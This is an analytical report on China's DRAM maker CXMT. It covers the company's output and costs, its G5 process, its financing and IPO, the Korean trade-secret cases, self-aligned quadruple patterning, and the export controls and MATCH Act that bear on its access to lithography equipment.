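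CXMT's sales offer another check. DRAM makers took in about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026 at an average price of $1.90 per gigabit, according to Counterpoint figures in 박. CXMT's revenue was $17.8 billion. Wang and colleagues estimate that its prices were 5 to 10 percent below the Big Three's early in the year. If that discount still held in the third quarter, CXMT sold about 10 billion gigabits, or 3.4 billion a month.

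Most of those chips started as wafers in the spring, when CXMT was probably processing about 290,000 a month. That works out at roughly 11,600 gigabits per wafer, close to the 12,400 in the table. The shortfall could come from a lower yield, older chips still in production or memory that CXMT had made but not yet sold.

Micron's revenue in the quarter was about $42 billion. If it sold at the average market price and processed about 355,000 wafers a month, it sold nearly 21,000 gigabits per wafer, well below the 26,100 for a fab running only the 1b process. By this estimate, a CXMT wafer yields about 56 percent as much memory as a Micron wafer. At the capacities Citrini forecasts for the end of 2026, CXMT's total output would be 52 percent of Micron's. This is probably a better estimate than the table's 44 percent because it reflects what Micron actually makes.

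### Cost per bit

With fewer bits per wafer, each bit costs more to make. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's DDR5 cost over 30 percent more per bit than the Big Three's in the first quarter of 2026.

That 30 percent penalty is smaller than the difference in output would suggest. If a CXMT wafer cost as much as a Micron wafer and gave 56 percent of the bits, each bit would cost nearly 80 percent more. To keep the penalty to 30 percent, CXMT would have to process a wafer for about a quarter less than Micron does. That may be why Yole Group, a research firm that estimates production costs by taking chips apart, describes the manufacturing costs of CXMT's DDR5 as "competitive". Yole's public summary gives no figure that would confirm this or rule it out.

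High costs hardly hurt CXMT in 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 89.53 percent in the third quarter. At the price assumed above, about $1.76 per gigabit, its production cost would be about 18 cents per gigabit. If CXMT's cost is 30 percent higher than a competitor's, as estimated, the competitor's would be about 14 cents.

CXMT spends about 4 cents more than its competitors on a gigabit that sells for well over a dollar. If the price fell to 20 cents, CXMT would keep 2 cents and a competitor would keep 6. CXMT's costs may also be falling. According to Zhang, chief executive Cao Kanyu said at the November briefing that fuller use of the fabs had spread their fixed costs over more wafers and that better yields had reduced manufacturing costs. CXMT did not publish the yields.

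### Revenue shares before and after the forecast

CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose from below 1 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (Park, 2026). The table compares its share with the Big Three's in three other quarters.

| Share of DRAM revenue | CXMT | Micron | SK hynix | Samsung | CXMT as a percentage of Micron |
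|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4% | 22% | 39% | 33% | 18% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 10% | 24% | 25% | 38% | 42% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9% | 21% | 29% | 38% | 43% |

CXMT thus earned about 43 percent as much from DRAM as Micron in the quarter when Citrini published its forecast that CXMT would nearly match Micron in wafers. Counterpoint rounds its shares, so the true figure could be from 40 to 46 percent.

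CXMT's revenue for the first half was 150.3 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026). Together with the third-quarter results, this implies that its revenue nearly doubled between the first quarter and the second, while the market grew by 57 percent. Guo Tao, an AI specialist, told the newspaper that the growth came mainly from better yields, more capacity and more mature products, and secondarily from the Big Three's shift to HBM.

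CXMT's revenue rose by 19 percent in the third quarter, less than the 24.5 percent that TrendForce estimated for all DRAM makers. CXMT lost ground to SK hynix, whose revenue rose by more than 40 percent, but not to Micron, which lost 3 points of market share.

Prices probably caused the dip in CXMT's share. The market's bit shipments grew by only about 4 percent, so its average price must have risen by around 20 percent. CXMT reported selling more memory than before. Its average price rose by about 14 percent if its shipments also grew by 4 percent, and by less if they grew faster. These figures are approximate because they combine data from two research firms, but they fit the June forecast by Wang and colleagues that CXMT's prices would fall further behind as its competitors sold more server memory. Counterpoint expects that growing sales of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, could reduce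 CXMT's share again.

### G5 and the claim to be on par with the best

The strongest reason to expect CXMT's output per wafer to improve is its new process, G5. CXMT announced on 20 September 2026 that G5 had entered mass production and that it was using the process for 24-gigabit LPDDR5X phone chips. Vice-president Luo Xiaodong described CXMT's process capability as "on par with the most advanced mass-produced nodes in the industry", according to China Daily's *CXMT mass-producing G5 DRAM as new 24Gb chips reach flagship phones* (2026). The company itself said more modestly that G5 was "closing the gap" with the most advanced processes, according to Zhang and Tao's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026).

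Outsiders can compare one dimension in CXMT's evidence with their own measurements of other chips, and on that dimension G5 matches the Big Three's 1b generation. The transistors in a DRAM chip sit on narrow parallel strips of silicon called active areas. CXMT gives half the distance from one strip to the next as 11.95 nanometres, so the full distance, or pitch, is 23.9 nanometres. Choe measured a pitch of 29.8 nanometres on G4, 24.0 on Micron's 1b, and about 23.5 on Samsung's and SK hynix's equivalents.

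CXMT cannot buy EUV lithography machines, so it reaches that pitch with quadruple patterning. A machine prints one set of lines, and further coating and etching steps turn each line into four finer ones.

A cell's area depends on the wordline and bitline pitches, which CXMT did not give in its announcement. If both shrank in the same proportion as the active pitch, G5's cell would measure about 0.00128 square micrometres, slightly smaller than Micron's on 1b. G5 would then be more advanced than 1a, the label SemiAnalysis gives it.

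The whole chip appears to have improved less than that. CXMT says G5 gives at least 50 percent more chips per wafer than G4, counting every chip as if it held 8 gigabits. A 50 percent gain would raise the number of 16-gigabit DDR5 chips per wafer from 970 to about 1,455 and their density to 0.36 gigabits per square millimetre. A G5 wafer would then hold about 23,300 gigabits before subtracting defective chips, which is 80 percent as much as a Micron wafer on 1b and 62 percent as much as one on 1c. Luo's claim is therefore reasonable for transistor spacing, but CXMT's figures don't support it for the amount of memory on a wafer unless the gain is far above 50 percent.

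Each new chip holds 24 gigabits, 50 percent more than its predecessor. CXMT's figure for the increase in memory per wafer already includes this gain, because the company converts its chips to an 8-gigabit standard. Multiplying the two increases would count the gain twice and give 125 percent more memory per wafer instead of 50 percent.

The 50 percent also does not allow for defects. *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that CXMT gave no yield, cost per working chip, order numbers or production volume. If G4 yields the assumed 80 percent, G5 would have to yield more than 53 percent to give more working memory per wafer than G4. New processes usually start with low yields, and Wang and colleagues expect this one to be difficult to ramp up.

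G5 will probably make little difference to CXMT's total output in 2026. If a fifth of its wafers were on G5 by the end of the year, with a 70 percent yield, its average output per wafer would rise by only about 6 percent. But if all 350,000 wafers were on G5, with an 85 percent yield, CXMT would make as much memory as it could from about 560,000 wafers on G4. A forecast that counts only wafers would leave out this increase, which is larger than the 150,000 wafers of new capacity that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to add in 2027 and 2028.

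### LPDDR6 and independent measurements

CXMT also began mass production of LPDDR6, the newest type of phone memory, in September, and the chips appear first in Xiaomi's 18 Fold. According to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026), CXMT's internal tests showed up to 60 percent higher peak bandwidth than LPDDR5X and 20 percent lower power use. SK hynix, a leading DRAM maker, announced in March that its own LPDDR6, made on the 1c process, was ready and planned to supply it in the second half of the year, so CXMT reached the market at about the same time.

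However, early production of a new type of memory can be very small. The Investor cites a Reuters report that Xiaomi aims to ship 200,000 to 300,000 of the phones, and quotes an official who warned that CXMT's capacity and yields for LPDDR6 could be lower than the announcement suggested. If each phone has 16 gigabytes of memory, 300,000 phones would need about 38 million gigabits. At its G4 output per wafer, CXMT could make that from roughly 3,000 wafers, or about 1 percent of a month's production.

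In November 2025 CXMT presented DDR5 chips for PCs that ran at up to 8,000 megabits per second and held up to 24 gigabits, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. By August 2026 the Chinese hardware brand Colorful had pushed a pair of modules with CXMT chips past 9,000, according to TrendForce's *CXMT DDR5 Reportedly Tops 9,000 MT/s on AMD Platform* (2026). Colorful did this by overclocking, which means running the memory faster than normal to find its limit. The result is good evidence that CXMT can make fast chips, but it doesn't show how many fit on a wafer or how many fail.

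The published measurements of chip size and density for CXMT's products cover G4 and earlier processes. *CXMT CXDB6CCBM-MAA_die G4 16 Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2026), which TechInsights published in January, covers another G4 chip. The figures for G5 come from CXMT. They deserve some trust because the company has kept to its expected schedule. Li reported that TechInsights expected the next process to enter mass production in late 2026. CXMT also says the 24-gigabit chips are in phones on sale in China, so a laboratory can buy one and measure the chip's area, but a measurement of the yield would still have to come from CXMT.

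### Forecasts of CXMT's share of bits

The two research firms that forecast CXMT's bit share expect it to rise slowly. SemiAnalysis expects 12 percent in 2027. Counterpoint Research put the share at about 9 percent in July 2026 and expects 11 percent by 2028. It expects CXMT's share of revenue to be 9 percent by then, the same as in the third quarter of 2026. Both forecasts came before the G5 announcement, but CXMT's published plans already included G5.

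SemiAnalysis's figures also imply that CXMT's output per wafer will rise only slightly, from 0.69 times the world average in 2025 to 0.71 times in 2027. G5 raises CXMT's output, but its competitors are moving to 1c over the same period, and CXMT is using more of its wafers for HBM. Most of the expected gain in bit share comes from adding wafers.

Counterpoint thinks CXMT needs a market share of at least about 15 percent to survive in the long term. Its research director, MS Hwang, compares CXMT with Taiwan's DRAM makers, which fell below that level in 2008, could not pay for their next fabs and ended up with about 3 percent.

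## How CXMT built its factories and paid for them

Unlike Taiwan's DRAM makers, CXMT kept getting money for new fabs, with state investors funding it through years of losses. Its first profitable year was 2025, nine years after its founding, and by then it had built capacity for more than 250,000 wafers a month. It drew its technology and engineers from Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

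### The memory cell from Qimonda

In 2015 a Chinese attempt to buy Micron failed, and China, one of the world's largest buyers of memory chips, still made almost no DRAM. The next year Hefei's city government started a DRAM company with Zhu Yiming, the founder of the flash-memory designer GigaDevice, according to Tech Buzz China and Huang's *CXMT* (2026). GigaDevice had no factories and no DRAM technology.

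The new company took its basic cell design from Qimonda, Europe's leading DRAM maker before it went bankrupt in January 2009. According to Wang and colleagues, Polaris Innovations, a subsidiary of the Canadian patent-licensing firm WiLAN, bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications for roughly 30 million euros in June 2015. Polaris licensed a large set of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's leaders have also said the company obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

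A licence protects a company from being sued over an invention, while documents help its engineers make the invention work. CXMT was already producing chips in 2019, before it signed the licence, so the main benefit was probably legal protection.

Qimonda's most useful invention for CXMT was the buried wordline, which makes the cell a quarter smaller. In older designs the wordline lies on the surface of the silicon, and the transistor's current passes beneath it through a short, straight channel. Shrinking the cell shortens the channel, and charge then leaks through it even when the transistor is off. Qimonda put the wordline in a trench, so current has to go down one side and up the other. This makes the channel longer without using more of the surface.

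The trench also moves the wordline away from the bitline. This reduces the bitline's capacitance, its tendency to soak up charge, and makes the cell easier to read. The signal that the sensing circuit has to detect is roughly:

change in bitline voltage = V/2 × Cs / (Cs + Cb)

V is the voltage of a stored 1, Cs is the capacitance of the cell and Cb is the capacitance of the bitline. If Cs is 10 units and Cb is 40, the signal is a fifth of V/2. Reducing Cb to 30 raises the signal to a quarter of V/2.

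Qimonda's cell was in the 46-nanometre class, and CXMT hired people who knew how to shrink it, which it has since done to well under half that size. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors and had run early development of the stacked capacitor, joined as a consultant. Ping Er-xuan, who assesses future technology for CXMT, had worked at Micron, SanDisk and the equipment maker Applied Materials. Qimonda had also employed 400 to 500 engineers at a research centre in Xi'an. Another Chinese company bought the centre, but Wang and colleagues think CXMT benefited as its engineers left for other jobs.

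### The Korean prosecutions

To manufacture a memory cell, a company needs both a cell design and a process recipe, which lists every manufacturing step in order, with the machine and settings for each. South Korean prosecutors allege that CXMT took its recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM from Samsung, which had spent 1.6 trillion won developing the process and introduced it in 2016.

Prosecutors say that a Samsung researcher who was leaving for CXMT copied out hundreds of process steps by hand and that CXMT used the notes to rebuild the process, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. The notes filled twelve pages, according to 채's (2026) summary of the Korean cases, *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. CXMT offered its Korean recruits at least twice their previous pay after tax.

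The most detailed public testimony comes from a man the Korean press names only as Jeon, who worked at Samsung for 28 years and then planned equipment purchases at CXMT. He denied the charges at his trial and received a seven-year sentence in April 2026. According to SamMobile (2026), he changed his account on appeal and testified that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had tried from the beginning to develop DRAM with Samsung's recipe.

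Jeon also told the court in September that he had been "100 percent" sure the recipe was Samsung's, because of an equipment order in 2018. CXMT bought about 1.5 trillion won of machines at once, enough for its full target capacity. A recipe determines how many machines of each kind a fab needs, so a company that orders them all before its recipe works may end up with the wrong ones. Jeon argued that nobody would take that risk without a proven recipe.

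This evidence is indirect, and Jeon was inconsistent about it. At a hearing on 1 October he said he had only suspected a leak and knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process, as 이 (2026) reported in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*. He also had something to gain by cooperating. On 22 October the Seoul High Court cut his sentence to five years, partly because he was testifying in other CXMT cases. Both sides then had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

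The documents are stronger evidence. Investigators found photographs of Samsung's recipe in a presentation file on a seized server. At the October hearing, prosecutors said that CXMT's recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after the company hired a specialist in ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon. They also found a 98.2 percent match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which materials they compared, since all DRAM makers have many steps in common. Prosecutors also allege that CXMT obtained SK hynix technology through a subcontractor in 2020.

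Most of the other defendants say they did not know that anyone had brought the recipe in illegally. In their account, former Samsung engineers worked out the process by pooling their experience and memories. The courts are still dealing with several of the cases:

- Kim, CXMT's first head of development, received seven years at his first trial, as Li reported, and six years on appeal. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent his case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on whether he had acquired, used and disclosed trade secrets.
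- Prosecutors charged Yang, a later head of development, and two of his team in October 2025. By December they had charged ten people, including Yang and Jeon.
- The researcher accused of copying the recipe is in China and is the subject of an Interpol red notice, a request to police worldwide to find and detain him.

CXMT declined to comment on the charges, as did Samsung and SK hynix.

The German and Korean accounts are compatible. Qimonda's work explains the structure of CXMT's cell, and Samsung's recipe, if the courts' findings stand, explains how CXMT learned to make a much smaller version so quickly. The 2016 notes don't explain all of CXMT's later progress, because its G4 and G5 processes are more advanced than the one in the notes. CXMT spent 11.07 billion yuan on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, 73 percent more than a year earlier, and has tested engineering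 samples from a sixth-generation process, according to 凤凰网's *长鑫科技前三季度营收2690亿元增738%，归母净利润1320亿元* (2026).

### Capacity from 2019 to 2025

| Date | Thousands of wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | Tech Buzz China and Huang |
| 2020 | 40 | TechSpot |
| Early 2024 | 100 | Fan and Li |
| First quarter of 2025 | 200 | Fan and Li |
| End of 2025 | 265 to 280 | Wang and colleagues; Nomura |

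CXMT's monthly capacity grew by less than 20,000 wafers a year between 2020 and early 2024, and then by about 90,000 a year until the end of 2025. The two figures from Fan and Li are for wafers that CXMT processed, so its capacity on those dates was probably a little higher, but the difference is too small to change this pattern.

Analysts initially projected that CXMT's output would grow by about 20 percent in 2025, but Omdia later forecast 2.73 million wafers for the year, 68 percent more than in 2024.

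### The existing fabs and the planned ones

| Site | Running in August 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Hefei | Two fabs, about 100,000 wafers a month each | A further fab, under construction |
| Beijing (Yizhuang district) | One fab, about 100,000 | A second fab next to the first, in early talks |
| Shanghai | None | A fab under construction, with room for over 400,000 on the whole site |

Wang and colleagues expect the Hefei and Beijing sites to reach full production in 2027, the same year the first phase in Shanghai starts up. A second Shanghai phase would follow by 2028.

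CXMT would have to add about 300,000 wafers a month to reach the 600,000 that Reuters calculated. Nomura forecasts 200,000 from the first two Shanghai phases, so about 100,000 more would have to come from elsewhere. Accounts of the Reuters report differ on where that capacity would be. Tom's Hardware includes the second Beijing fab in the total, while TweakTown's *CXMT is considering a second Beijing DRAM fab* reaches 600,000 with Hefei and Shanghai alone.

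The Beijing fab is the least certain of the three. CXMT has not disclosed the fab's size or cost, but a leading-edge DRAM fab usually costs well over $10 billion. CXMT was asking the local development zone for at least 60 million yuan, about $8.9 million, so most of the money would have to come from CXMT itself or from other investors. Several state-owned technology companies have shown interest.

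### From an empty cleanroom to full output

Citrini estimates that CXMT builds a cleanroom in about 12 months, roughly half the usual time. Each cleanroom needs filtered air, a floor that hardly vibrates, and pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. Hefei's government can probably speed up construction more than most city governments could, because it is one of CXMT's main investors and controls land and permits.

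The city has gathered suppliers around the fabs too. Wang and colleagues describe a gas plant on the site and two chip-packaging firms next door or across the street, one of which gets over 99 percent of its revenue from CXMT. CXMT also proposes to build beside an existing fab in Beijing, which would let it share experienced staff between the two fabs.

Before a finished cleanroom can make chips, CXMT has to buy and install the machines and check that each one does its step accurately. Engineers then send trial wafers through the whole manufacturing process, work out why chips fail and adjust the settings. Large customers run their own tests before they order in volume. CXMT has to repeat much of this whenever it adds a group of machines, so a fab's output rises in stages.

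A trial wafer spends 77 days in the fab if each of 615 steps takes three hours, including waiting time. A team that waited for each result before starting the next trial could run fewer than five a year. Engineers save time by running trials in parallel and testing parts of the recipe separately, but some faults appear only in finished chips.

CXMT took three years from its founding to reach 20,000 wafers a month, and about another five to reach 100,000. Building cleanrooms faster would have saved perhaps a year per building. With six fabs, CXMT would also need thousands of experienced engineers. Tom's Hardware lists the supply of these engineers and access to machines among the main limits on the company's expansion.

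### Who paid for the fabs

When private investors refused to back the project, Hefei's state funds provided 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan. Tech Buzz China and Huang instead describe an 80 percent state stake in a 150-billion-yuan project. The two accounts are consistent if 150 billion was the long-term plan and 18 billion was the first phase, since 14.4 billion is also 80 percent of 18 billion.

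At the end of 2025, after its first profitable year, CXMT still had an accumulated deficit (past losses minus profits) of about 36.65 billion yuan. The state funds bore much of it, alongside the other shareholders. Wang and colleagues stress that Hefei's funds never sold their shares, and could wait because they had no private clients expecting a return by a fixed date.

Building the fabs took far more money than covering the losses. CXMT's third-quarter report implies that the group had total assets of about 337 billion yuan at the end of 2025, of which its own shareholders' equity covered only 57 billion. The other 280 billion came from lenders, suppliers and the co-owners of its fabs.

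CXMT owns less than a third of two of its main fab companies. It has a 30.68 percent economic stake in Changxin Xinqiao and 31.72 percent in Changxin Jidian Beijing, but controls 73 and 75 percent of the votes through agreements with other investors. Two companies linked to the local development zone backed the Beijing fab. Sharing ownership let CXMT expand without providing all the money itself. Because it controls both companies, it counts all of their revenue and profit in its own accounts.

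CXMT's shareholders receive only part of that profit. In 2025 the group earned 7.14 billion yuan, but just 1.87 billion belonged to them. Wang and colleagues warned that the group figure overstated shareholders' earnings about fourfold.

That ratio has since changed a great deal. CXMT's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 88.98 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *长鑫科技预计第四季度毛利率保持稳定，第三季度净利润环比增约19.38%* (2026), and its shareholders were entitled to 54.4 billion of that, or 61 percent. If outside investors still own about 69 percent of the two fab companies, those companies earned roughly 50 billion yuan and the rest of the group earned about 39 billion.

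The group's profit rose 19 percent from the second quarter, but the shareholders' part rose only 3 percent. On the same assumption, the partly owned fabs accounted for all the growth. They may have been adding wafers faster than the rest of the group, or CXMT may have changed the prices its companies charge one another.

CXMT says it has no controlling shareholder. At the end of September its largest shareholder was Qinghui Jidian, a Hefei investment partnership, with 19.21 percent. Another Hefei company had 10.38 percent, China's national chip fund 7.74 percent and Anhui province's investment company 7.01 percent. The last three together held 25 percent, or 44 percent with Qinghui Jidian, which Wang and colleagues appear to count as a state investor. Alibaba's cloud business, which is also a customer, had 3.42 percent.

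### Why the listing raised 57.9 billion yuan instead of 29.5 billion

Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* reported on 9 July that CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan on the Star Market. That is the amount CXMT's listed projects needed. A week later, Counterpoint Research put the amount at 57.9 billion yuan, which is what investors paid.

The gap comes almost entirely from the share price. In June, Wang and colleagues calculated that CXMT could raise 29.5 billion yuan by issuing a tenth of its enlarged share capital, about 6.69 billion shares, at 4.41 yuan each. CXMT set the price at 8.66 yuan, and the same number of shares at that price would raise 57.9 billion yuan.

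The final amount was probably even higher. Qinghui Jidian held 21.67 percent of CXMT before the listing, and a sale of 6.69 billion new shares would have reduced this to 19.5 percent. Its actual stake fell to 19.21 percent, which suggests that CXMT issued about 15 percent more shares than that. Underwriters often have an option to sell about that many extra shares when demand is strong. The larger sale would have raised about 66.6 billion yuan. CXMT's accounts support this estimate, because shareholders' equity grew by about 68 billion yuan more in nine months than profits can explain.

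CXMT assigned 13 billion of the original 29.5 billion to upgrading its DRAM technology, 7.5 billion to upgrading production lines and 9 billion to research. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus, but Counterpoint lists HBM3 and new manufacturing capacity among the uses of the proceeds. The extra money may explain the difference, since CXMT's original projects do not need it.

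### State money and high prices

CXMT could not have paid for the capacity it had at the end of 2025 from its profits. Its output doubled in the year to early 2025, while it was earning almost nothing on its chips. Wang and colleagues put its gross margin for 2024 at minus 4.7 percent. Tech Buzz China and Huang give plus 5 percent for its main business, which would still not have paid for a fab.

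The large price increases came later. CXMT's average price rose by 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025, 68 percent in the fourth and 57 percent in the first quarter of 2026, more than quadrupling in nine months. CXMT must have ordered most of the machines running at the end of 2025 before it received much of the extra revenue. State funds, fab co-owners and lenders paid for those machines. The public accounts do not separate state from private money among the co-owners and lenders, so the state's exact share is uncertain.

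In 2026 high prices became by far the larger source of money. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 7.1 times as high as a year earlier, while its wafer capacity grew by about 40 percent over roughly the same period, based on Omdia's average for 2025 and Counterpoint's July estimate. Revenue per wafer was therefore about five times as high. Better yields and newer products helped, but most of that increase came from higher prices.

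CXMT's operations brought in 254.8 billion yuan (about $38 billion) of cash in the first nine months, over four times the 57.9 billion yuan from its listing and more than three times the $10 billion often given as the minimum cost of a leading-edge fab. Some of this cash belongs to the fabs' co-owners, and CXMT may need some of it for taxes and other bills it had not yet paid. Customers had also paid 7 billion yuan in advance, up from 0.4 billion at the end of 2025.

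CXMT could stay profitable through a steep fall in prices, but it could not build as much. Production costs were about 12.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, a little over a tenth of revenue. If prices fell by three-quarters and nothing else changed, quarterly revenue would be about 30 billion yuan, leaving about 13 billion after production and research costs. Over a year that comes to $8 billion, less than the price of one fab. CXMT would then depend on outside investors again to keep expanding at its current pace.

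CXMT has more cash than it has so far been able to spend on factories. Its total assets doubled to 672.5 billion yuan between the end of 2025 and September 2026, an increase the company attributes mainly to cash and short-term investments. In October its chairman, Zhu Yiming, proposed buying back 1 to 2 billion yuan of shares, according to Business Standard's *China's CXMT swings to profit* (2026).

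## Whether China's memory makers can get the machines they need

CXMT has more cash than it can quickly spend on fabs, but it relies on foreign companies for lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. ASML of the Netherlands makes most of the scanners that can print DRAM's finest patterns, and Japan's Nikon makes most of the others. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict sales of this equipment to China. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further and stop China from buying any more immersion scanners.

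### Printing lines closer together than one exposure allows

A scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and a lens projects a smaller image of it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest set of parallel lines it can print has a half-pitch, or half the distance from one line to the next, of:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the mask, the lighting and the coating, and it can't fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. An immersion scanner uses 193-nanometre light and fills the gap between lens and wafer with water, which raises the NA from about 0.93 to 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.27, the scanner can print lines about 77 nanometres apart.

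The silicon strips in CXMT's G5 process are 23.9 nanometres apart, less than a third of that. To make them, a fab prints a coarser pattern and multiplies the lines in stages:

1. The scanner prints lines 95.6 nanometres apart, four times the final distance, and an etching machine copies them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition machine covers the lines with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from every flat surface, so that it remains only as a wall on each side of each line.
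4. Another etching step removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where each line was, and the pattern is twice as dense.
5. The fab repeats steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new lines, which doubles the density again.
6. The scanner exposes the wafer through other masks to mark where the long lines should be cut into separate pieces, and the fab etches the finished pattern into the silicon.

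Engineers call this self-aligned quadruple patterning. Its limit with an immersion scanner is a pitch of about 19 nanometres, a quarter of 77.

The method adds production time and lowers yield. If it adds 12 steps to each of five layers, and each step takes three hours including waiting, a wafer spends another 7.5 days in the fab. If each of those 60 steps also ruins 0.1 percent of the chips, the yield falls by about 6 percent. These numbers are illustrative. The fab also has to buy more deposition and etching machines and find floor space for them.

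Some of the lost yield comes from uneven spacing. After the first doubling, one gap between walls is as wide as the original line, and the next gap is whatever space is left. A line that is 2 nanometres too wide therefore makes one gap 2 nanometres too wide and the next 2 nanometres too narrow.

The cuts are the hardest part for the scanner because they need separate exposures that line up with the existing pattern to within a few nanometres. This accuracy is called overlay, and governments use it to decide which scanners to restrict.

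### How far DRAM can go without EUV

An EUV scanner uses 13.5-nanometre light. With an NA of 0.33 and a k₁ of 0.33, it prints lines about 27 nanometres apart in one exposure. That is wider than the spacing in G5, so the tightest lines in DRAM still need multi-patterning even with EUV. EUV helps more with cuts, contact holes and wiring, where one EUV exposure can replace several immersion exposures.

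Micron's history is the best guide to how far a DRAM maker can get without EUV. Samsung and SK hynix adopted EUV for their 1a processes in 2021. Micron made both 1a and 1b with immersion scanners alone and first used EUV for 1c, which it began sampling to customers in 2025. The strips in CXMT's G5 are about as close together as those in Micron's 1b, so CXMT is doing what Micron has already done with the same type of scanner. But Micron could buy the newest immersion models and had the full support of its American suppliers.

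No DRAM maker has mass-produced 1c without EUV. The cuts and contacts would be harder to make than the lines, because they would need more exposures, each with less room for error. The line spacing would still be feasible, since another 10 percent shrink from G5 would give a pitch of 21.5 nanometres, above the limit of 19. Citrini's forecast for 2030 includes 150,000 wafers a month of 1c at CXMT, which the company would have to make without EUV.

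### The controls that already apply to CXMT

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the current controls on 7 October 2022 by amending the Export Administration Regulations. It required a licence to send American equipment to Chinese fabs that make DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. It also barred Americans from supporting those fabs without permission. Japan and the Netherlands later adopted their own lists of controlled equipment.

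| In force | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for equipment and support for advanced Chinese fabs |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i as well |
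| December 2024 and January 2025 | United States | New definitions of advanced DRAM |

In December 2024, in the same rule that barred sales of HBM to China, BIS changed the American definition of advanced DRAM, replacing the 18-nanometre test with two measurements that a laboratory can check. A chip counted as advanced if its memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. CXMT's G4 chip has a cell of 0.0020 square micrometres and a density of 0.239, so it narrowly avoided the definition on both counts. In January 2025 BIS changed the thresholds to 0.0026 and 0.20, which brought G4 under the definition.

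The Dutch rule, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, requires a licence to export certain machines. In 2023 it covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, so Chinese fabs could still buy slightly older models until the Dutch government added those in 2024. The government can still approve sales of the machines the rule covers. Van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, described ASML's immersion exports in April as only partially curbed.

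Differences between the three countries' rules give Chinese buyers ways to get machines. TrendForce notes that they can buy from suppliers under looser rules, or put machines in fabs for older chips that the controls do not directly cover.

CXMT does not appear to be on the US Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* named SMIC, Huawei and the flash-memory maker YMTC as the Chinese chip companies on the list, and accounts of the MATCH Act through early December do not mention CXMT being added. The Pentagon put CXMT on a separate list of companies with alleged military ties in January 2025, but that list does not control exports. The existing restrictions on CXMT are based on what its fabs make, so they apply without a listing. A listing would extend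 them to goods unrelated to advanced chips.

### What happened after American engineers left

TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* reported on 14 February 2025 that American suppliers had begun withdrawing staff from CXMT's fabs in response to the January rule. TrendForce judged that the controls now covered every process CXMT used. It expected the withdrawal to disrupt CXMT's process development, wafer input and yields in 2025 and 2026, resulting in lower memory output.

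CXMT grew quickly anyway. Omdia forecast that the company's wafer output would rise by about two-thirds in 2025, and G5 entered mass production in 2026. The withdrawal may have hurt the company, since the loss of the engineers who knew the American machines best could be one reason for G4's apparently low yield. But TrendForce was wrong if it expected the loss to stop CXMT's expansion.

ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, could keep working in the fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in China even if they could no longer sell the same models there. America's Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service machines at advanced fabs. CXMT's growth since February 2025 is therefore good evidence that a Chinese memory maker can run American deposition, etching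 and inspection machines without their makers' help. It is much weaker evidence that one can run scanners without help, because ASML stayed in the fabs.

### What the MATCH Act would ban

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026. Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democratic senator Andy Kim introduced a companion bill in the Senate. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would ban sales of certain machines to anyone in China and would also restrict equipment, parts and support for all fabs belonging to five companies, including CXMT.

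As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *MATCH Act* (2026) lists all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the distinction between older and newer models that the Dutch rule is based on. The bill also lists equipment for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and the vertical connections in stacked chips. It exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate, a description that fits SK hynix's DRAM fab in Wuxi.

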